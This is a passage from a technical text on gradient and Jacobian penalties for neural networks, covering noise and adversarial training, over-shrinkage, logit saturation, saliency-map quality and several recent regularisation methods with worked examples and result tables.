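Rifai and colleagues (2011) applied a related penalty in contractive autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns an input into a code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. The penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian, which makes the code less sensitive to small changes in the input. If unit j of a one-layer encoder computes φ(zⱼ), where zⱼ is a weighted sum of the inputs, this norm has a simple formula:

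‖J‖²_F = Σⱼ φ′(zⱼ)² Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ².

The program can calculate the norm of the encoder's Jacobian during the forward pass. But the encoder could shrink this norm just by halving every entry of the code while the decoder doubled its weights to compensate. Contractive autoencoders avoid this by using the same weights in the encoder and decoder.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) returned to the loss gradient and applied the penalty to deep image classifiers. They reported that the penalty made the networks' gradients easier for people to interpret and made the networks harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) penalised the Jacobian of all the logits, using random combinations to reduce computation, and also reported better robustness.

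### Training with noise

For squared loss, adding noise to the inputs has almost the same effect as a gradient penalty. Let r = f(x) − y be the model's error, g its input gradient and H its Hessian. If the noise ε is independent for each feature, with mean zero and variance σ², then

f(x + ε) − y ≈ r + g·ε + ½εᵀHε.

Squaring and averaging over the noise gives

E[(f(x + ε) − y)²] ≈ r² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²r tr(H),

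where tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. The second term is a gradient penalty with λ = σ². The third comes from multiplying the error by the curvature.

For f(x) = x² at x = 1, with σ = 0.1 and a label of 1, the error is zero and the formula gives 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. The exact average is 0.0403. If the label is 0, the error is 1 and the formula gives 1 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 1.06, while the exact average is 1.0603. Leaving out the curvature term, 0.02, would miss a third of the increase.

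Bishop showed in 1995 that the curvature term can be dropped near the end of training. With enough data, the best model predicts the average label for each input, so its errors average to zero and the term vanishes. Bauer and Müller (2025) point out in *Noise & Pattern* that the term also vanishes for ReLU networks when the evaluation point lies inside a single linear piece.

Training with noise doesn't require differentiating a second time, but one noisy copy per step gives only a rough estimate of the penalty. If the noise is large enough to cross kinks, the estimate also depends on how the model behaves further from the data.

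### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training uses the most harmful perturbation instead of a random one. It minimises the average of

max ℓ(x + δ, y), where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

Here ε is the limit on each change. If g is now the gradient of the loss, the first-order approximation is ℓ(x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(x, y) + g·δ. The sum g·δ is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, so the worst loss is approximately

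ℓ(x, y) + ε Σᵢ|gᵢ| = ℓ(x, y) + ε‖g‖₁.

Limiting the Euclidean length of δ instead gives a penalty of ε‖g‖₂. In each case, the penalty is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which the earlier table of perturbations lists beside the corresponding limit.

This penalty uses the gradient norm itself, whereas double backpropagation uses its square. When the perturbation to each feature is limited separately, the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries gᵢ. The derivative of gᵢ² is 2gᵢ, so a squared penalty puts little pressure on entries that are already small. The derivative of |gᵢ| is 1 or −1 for any nonzero entry, so small entries can shrink to zero. This would help explain why adversarially trained networks often have sparse gradient maps.

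The first-order approximation can badly underestimate the worst loss. Suppose a linear classifier gives an example a margin of 5, and the worst allowed perturbation lowers the margin by 3. The approximation predicts that the log-loss will rise from 0.0067 to 0.027, but the true loss at a margin of 2 is 0.127. Adversarial training can account for this because it evaluates the loss at the altered input, usually after a search of several steps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* used 40 steps for small images, each with its own forward and backward pass, so adversarial training can take far longer than training with a gradient penalty.

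### When the penalty shrinks real effects

Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x, where x has mean zero and variance 1, and we fit f(x) = wx with a penalty of 0.5w². The average loss is

(2 − w)² + 0.5w².

Setting its derivative to zero gives 3w = 4, so w = 1.33. The model has the right form, but it underestimates the slope by a third even with unlimited data. At x = 3 it predicts 4 instead of 6.

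Training on inputs with added noise of variance 0.5 produces the same slope. If the readings the model receives in use will contain that much noise, 1.33 is the best slope, because part of every high reading is likely to be noise. That slope is a mistake only if the readings will be more accurate.

The amount of shrinkage also depends on the units. If the same feature is recorded in units that make its values ten times as large, its true slope becomes 0.2 and its variance 100. The same penalty then gives a slope of 0.199, which is only 0.5% too small. An unscaled penalty therefore suppresses some features much more than others because of their units.

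Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, measured over-shrinkage in networks that predicted house prices in California and the strength of concrete. R² is the share of the variation in the target that the model explains:

| Strength λ | Houses: average Jacobian norm | Houses: R² | Concrete: average Jacobian norm | Concrete: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.94 | 0.771 | 4.169 | 0.843 |
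| 0.1 | 0.708 | 0.628 | 1.027 | 0.733 |
| 0.3 | 0.392 | 0.559 | 0.434 | 0.621 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.425 | 0.151 | 0.480 |

On house prices, the weakest penalty in the table cut the average gradient norm by 98% and lowered R² by 0.14. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy further but had little sensitivity left to remove.

Dhar and colleagues accepted some loss of accuracy because they wanted networks that a short mathematical formula could approximate. Across 20 datasets, formulas fitted to the predictions of penalised networks had an R² 0.053 higher on average than formulas fitted to those of ordinary networks. They chose the penalty strength separately for each training run, from values as low as 0.001.

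Over-shrinkage happens because the penalty pulls the slope towards zero. A penalty of 0.5(w − 2)² would have caused no error in the example, but using it requires knowing the right slope in advance. Bauer and Müller's autoencoder for finding defects in photographs of manufactured goods is a case where the right Jacobian is partly known. The autoencoder should repair defects and leave everything else unchanged, so in normal areas a small change in the input should produce the same change in the output. Bauer and Müller therefore add identical noise to the input and to the target image. Near a given input, the error changes by

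Jε − ε = (J − I)ε,

where I is the identity matrix. The same averaging as before gives a penalty of σ²‖J − I‖²_F, plus a curvature term. In their example pictures, the autoencoder trained this way reproduced fine detail better than one trained without the noise.

### When saturation hides the sensitivity

Training can reduce a penalty on the probability's gradient by scaling up the logits, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Suppose a two-class model gives an input a logit of 1, measured relative to the other class. The probability is 0.731, and its derivative with respect to the logit is 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197. If training multiplies the last layer's output by ten, the logit becomes 10 and the probability 0.99995. The derivative with respect to the original logit is then 10 × 0.0000454 = 0.00045, more than 400 times smaller.

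The decision boundary is still where the original logit equals zero, so the same perturbations change the prediction. The sensitivity has moved to the boundary, where the derivative has risen from 0.25 to 2.5, but few training inputs lie there. For this input, the change lowers both the penalty and the log-loss, which falls from 0.31 to 0.00005.

When the penalty is on the gradient of the log-loss, a network can still reduce it on correctly classified examples by scaling up its logits enough, which changes none of its predicted classes. On misclassified examples, scaling up the logits increases both the loss and its gradient. For example, multiplying a logit of −1 by ten raises the loss from 1.3 to 10 and the size of its derivative with respect to the original logit from 0.73 to 10. The problem is therefore most likely in a network that already classifies every training example correctly.

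An attacker who follows the gradient of the probability may get stuck where that gradient is nearly zero. This can make the model look robust, even though an attacker who follows the gradient of the logit would still find the same adversarial examples.

Penalising logit differences closes this loophole, since the factor of ten multiplies their squared gradient by 100. But any gradient penalty constrains the slope only where we evaluate it. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, and the model's output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0.01 and x = 0.03 and is flat everywhere else. The penalty is zero at both training inputs, yet raising the first input by 0.03 changes the output from 0 to 1.

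One alternative is to penalise the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. With ReLUs, the product of these norms limits the slope everywhere, including far from the data. When predicting house prices, Dhar and colleagues found a similar trade-off between sensitivity and accuracy with both methods. A spectral penalty gave an average Jacobian norm of 0.24 and an R² of 0.49, while a Jacobian penalty gave 0.26 and 0.51.

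### Why gradient maps become cleaner

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) found that the smoothed gradient maps of ordinary networks were noisy, while those of adversarially trained networks were sparser and followed the outlines of objects.

Etmann and colleagues (2019) connected robustness to the alignment between the gradient and the image. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, the distance from x to the decision boundary is

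|w·x| / ‖w‖,

which is the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the gradient w. For x = (3, 4), the weights (5, 0) give a distance of 3, and the weights (3, 4) give the largest possible distance, 5. Training a model to keep its inputs far from the boundary therefore turns its gradient towards the images themselves.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the formula assumes that the boundary passes through the point where every pixel is zero. Adding a constant to all pixel values and adjusting the bias leaves the gradient and the distances unchanged, but it changes the angle between the gradient and the image.

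Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain the maps using the data manifold, the small part of input space where realistic inputs lie. They argue that the gradients of robust models look meaningful because these models are especially insensitive to changes that lead away from the manifold. An earlier example shows how a penalty could have this effect. When x₂ equalled x₁ in every training example, the true model 2x₁ predicted no better than x₁ + x₂ or 5x₁ − 3x₂. Their squared gradient norms are 4, 2 and 34 respectively. A very weak penalty therefore selects x₁ + x₂, whose gradient (1, 1) points along the line on which the data lie. Because the labels determine the slope along this line, the penalty removes only the slope at right angles to it.

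The two explanations make different predictions if x₂ always equals x₁ + 5. The penalty still selects the gradient (1, 1), because the inputs still vary in that direction, but a typical input, such as (1, 6), now points in a different direction. The gradient therefore aligns with the differences between inputs rather than with the input itself.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju found that, in networks trained with gradient penalties, noise or adversarial examples, robustness to changes away from the manifold went together with more meaningful-looking gradients. They also found that excessive robustness suppresses sensitivity along the manifold, which harms accuracy. Too much shrinkage also harms accuracy in the regression example.

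Cleaner maps can also reflect a change in what the network uses. Zhang and Zhu altered the texture of photographs from 256 categories but left the shapes mostly intact. Of the photographs each network had classified correctly before the change, an ordinary network still recognised 17% and an adversarially trained network 22%. The adversarially trained network was less accurate on the original photographs (79% against 83%). On a second dataset, the corresponding figures after the change were 7% and 18%. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because an ordinary network that Zhang and Zhu deliberately undertrained did no better than the fully trained one on either dataset.

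### Cleaner, steadier and more faithful

The x₁ + x₂ model also shows why a cleaner gradient may not describe the world more accurately. Its gradient, (1, 1), describes the model correctly, but the true derivatives are (2, 0). The penalty has divided the effect of one feature between two that always occur together.

Changing the training also produces a different model, so the clean gradient map of an adversarially trained network can't explain the decisions of the ordinary network it was meant to replace. But the new network's gradients may be a better guide to how it responds to larger input changes, or to which pixels matter. Shah and colleagues' comparison supports the second possibility, since the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful for classification in adversarially trained networks.

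*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combined adversarial training with feature-map smoothing. After the network's first block of layers, a filter blurs each feature map slightly, and the network adds a learned mixture of the blurred maps to the originals. The results for plain gradients were:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Output-side instability (lower is better) | Pixel-removal score (higher is better) |
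|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
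| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the first two datasets, but the removal score barely changed on Fashion MNIST and Imagenette. Adding smoothing improved the removal score on all three datasets, most clearly on Imagenette, where it also reduced accuracy by another four points.

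The instability column divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits when the input changes slightly. Adversarial training makes the logits change less, which can raise the ratio even if the map has become steadier. When the researchers compared maps before and after adding noise to the images, without dividing by the change in the logits, adversarial training made the maps steadier and smoothing made them steadier still. When measured by the ratio, however, smoothing left the maps slightly less stable than ordinary training did on every dataset. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a simple average reduced the ratio on Imagenette to 2.52, below the value for ordinary training.

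The study also asked 65 graduate students to rate maps of Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On a 1-to-5 scale, their agreement with "I trust the model's classification" averaged 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. Yet the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many errors as the ordinary ones, and their maps did little better in the removal test. The ratings are good evidence that people prefer these maps, but they also show that a clean map can increase trust in a less accurate model.

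### Steadier gradients without a penalty

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose getting steadier gradients by raising the learning rate, the size of each training step, until training is close to becoming unstable. Large steps make it hard for training to settle where a small change in the weights would change the loss sharply. This affects inputs too, because the first layer multiplies the input x by its weights W. For any small change d,

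W(x + d) = (W + ΔW)x, with ΔW = Wd xᵀ/‖x‖².

Changing the input by d therefore has the same effect as changing the first layer's weights by ΔW. If the network hardly responds to small changes in these weights, it also can't respond strongly to small changes in the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a related result about the curvature that makes gradient maps fragile, but they assume that training has almost converged and that a particular ratio of layer activations to weights doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

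They tested the idea on Imagenette by searching for small input changes that turned the log-probability's gradient as far as possible while barely changing the output. They scored the change in direction from 0, where the gradient kept its direction, to 2, where it reversed.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: gradient instability | Vision transformer: accuracy | Vision transformer: gradient instability |
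|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation function, substituted after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

For ResNet-50, the high learning rate worked almost as well as the explicit penalty and took about a quarter of the time. The last row shows why stability alone is a poor goal. The gradients there are perfectly steady, but the accuracy is 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

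The ordinary networks were probably a weak comparison, since changing the learning rate alone raised accuracy by six points. The researchers also tuned the learning rate when they used the explicit penalty, so part of the penalty's apparent benefit may come from that tuning. They trained all the networks from scratch on fairly small datasets. Their method often failed to stabilise maps based on a transformer's attention weights, which depend on softmax in a different way.

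### Penalising each layer

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, applies the contractive autoencoder's formula to every layer:

(1/L) Σₗ Σⱼ φ′(zⱼ)² ‖Wⱼ‖²,

where l runs over the L layers, j runs over the units in a layer and Wⱼ is the row of weights for unit j. Each layer's term is the squared Frobenius norm of that layer's own Jacobian. A few lines of code can calculate the penalty from the forward pass, without double backpropagation.

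The DREG penalty differs from a penalty on the input gradient of the whole network. A two-layer network whose layers have slopes of 10 and 0.1 has an overall slope of 1, and so does one whose layers both have a slope of 1. The DREG penalty is 50 for the first network and 1 for the second. It therefore favours networks that do not amplify a signal in one layer and shrink it in another.

Martnishn compared six training methods in 960 runs, covering eight datasets, four activation functions and five random seeds. Average test accuracy was 76.70% for DREG, 76.55% for dropout, 76.36% for a penalty on the loss gradient and 76.27% with no regularisation. DREG's advantage over no regularisation was statistically significant but tiny, and its advantage over dropout was not significant. DREG's largest gain was 1.29 percentage points over the average of the other methods, on 3,500 handwritten digits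 with 40% of the labels corrupted.

DREG was the best method on four of the eight datasets with GELU activations and on none with tanh. Tanh levels off in both directions, so a network can reduce φ′ by saturating its units instead of becoming less sensitive in a useful way. This might explain the difference, although Martnishn didn't test it. The suggestion that DREG could help the largest modern models goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from networks with two or three hidden layers.

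### Penalising sensitivity to shortcuts

A uniform penalty reduces sensitivity to both useful and misleading features. Ross and colleagues had already proposed a more selective version in 2017, in which a person marks the parts of each input that shouldn't matter and the penalty applies only there.

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, try to find the misleading features automatically. Their method, SITAR, trains a classifier together with an encoder that learns to describe each image with separate features, such as colour and shape. For each batch of images, SITAR calculates the absolute correlation vⱼ of each feature with the label, then adds noise with standard deviation αvⱼ to that feature before the classifier receives it. This assumes that the features most strongly correlated with the label are shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

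For log-loss with two classes, averaging over this noise adds approximately

½α² Σⱼ vⱼ² p(1 − p)(∂m/∂zⱼ)²

and a curvature term, where m is the difference between the two logits and zⱼ is feature j. The factor p(1 − p) leaves the saturation loophole open. SITAR also penalises the squared change in the logits caused by the noise, which adds

α² Σⱼ vⱼ² ‖∂f/∂zⱼ‖²,

where f is the vector of logits. This term has no such factor, so making the classifier more confident doesn't reduce it.

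One test used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 90% of the training images and usually contradicted it in the test images. An ordinary classifier labelled 27% of the test images correctly, and SITAR labelled 72% correctly. The highest achievable accuracy was about 75%, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Adding equal noise to every feature did not help, so the improvement depended on targeting the noise at particular features.

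The gains were smaller on photographs. When the training images always showed landbirds and waterbirds against their usual backgrounds, accuracy for the worst-classified combination of bird and background rose from 24% to 31%. On tissue samples from hospitals not in the training data, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.3%, but SITAR's results varied by about two points between runs.

The assumption fails when the feature most strongly correlated with the label is the one the classifier should use. When colour carried no information in the digit test, SITAR reduced accuracy on the test images from 74% to 70%. Pal and colleagues consider this loss modest, but in a medical model the penalty might reduce reliance on the best genuine sign of a disease.

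### Penalising every output of a critic

Li and colleagues studied a critic that scores many parts of an image separately. Averaging its outputs before differentiating can make opposing gradients cancel. They tested a penalty on the gradient norm of each output while training an image generator. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values being better.

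Li and colleagues got an FID of 12.08 when they penalised the average output and 11.03 when they penalised every output. The per-output penalty did better at every strength they tried. An approximation that saved computation by avoiding the second differentiation scored 14.49, worse than either exact form. The researchers report the best FID from each run, so all these values are probably slightly better than a fresh test would give.

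### Choosing a penalty and checking its effect

For regression, it is natural to penalise the gradient of the prediction. For classification, the loss gradient is convenient because it is a single vector and connects directly to adversarial training. If the network already fits almost every training example, penalising the gradients of logit differences is safer, because high confidence doesn't shrink them as it does the loss gradient. Subtracting the average logit from every logit before computing the Jacobian removes the shared part that doesn't affect the probabilities.

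The norm should match the disturbance we expect. The squared L2 norm suits independent measurement errors, with each derivative first multiplied by the typical error of its feature. The L1 norm suits an attacker who can change every feature slightly. If the output should stay the same only under certain changes, such as a different scanner or background colour, it is better to penalise the model's response to those changes alone.

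For squared loss, we can use the noise calculation to choose a starting value for the penalty strength, λ. If a sensor's error will have a standard deviation of 0.1 in use, and the training readings are accurate, λ should be about 0.01. If the training readings already contain the same error, the model has learned to allow for it, and a penalty of this size would correct for it a second time. For other losses, we can try strengths that differ by a factor of three or ten and compare them on validation data, including inputs with realistic disturbances. Each setting needs several training runs, because many of the gains reported for these methods are no larger than the variation between runs.

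Over-shrinkage is visible in the validation data. A straight line fitted to the true values against the predictions should have a slope of about 1. In the example with y = 2x and predictions of 1.33x, the slope is 1.5, which shows that the predictions vary too little. The average error alone wouldn't identify over-shrinkage as the cause.

To detect saturation, we can record the logits' size and gradients alongside the penalised norm. If the probability's gradient falls while the logits grow and the ratio of margin to logit gradient stays the same, the decision boundary has probably not moved away from the data. A robustness test should then attack the logit difference over several steps and include attacks that don't use gradients. It should also include changes that ought to alter the prediction, such as turning a 3 into an 8, because a model whose prediction stays the same has lost sensitivity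 it needs.
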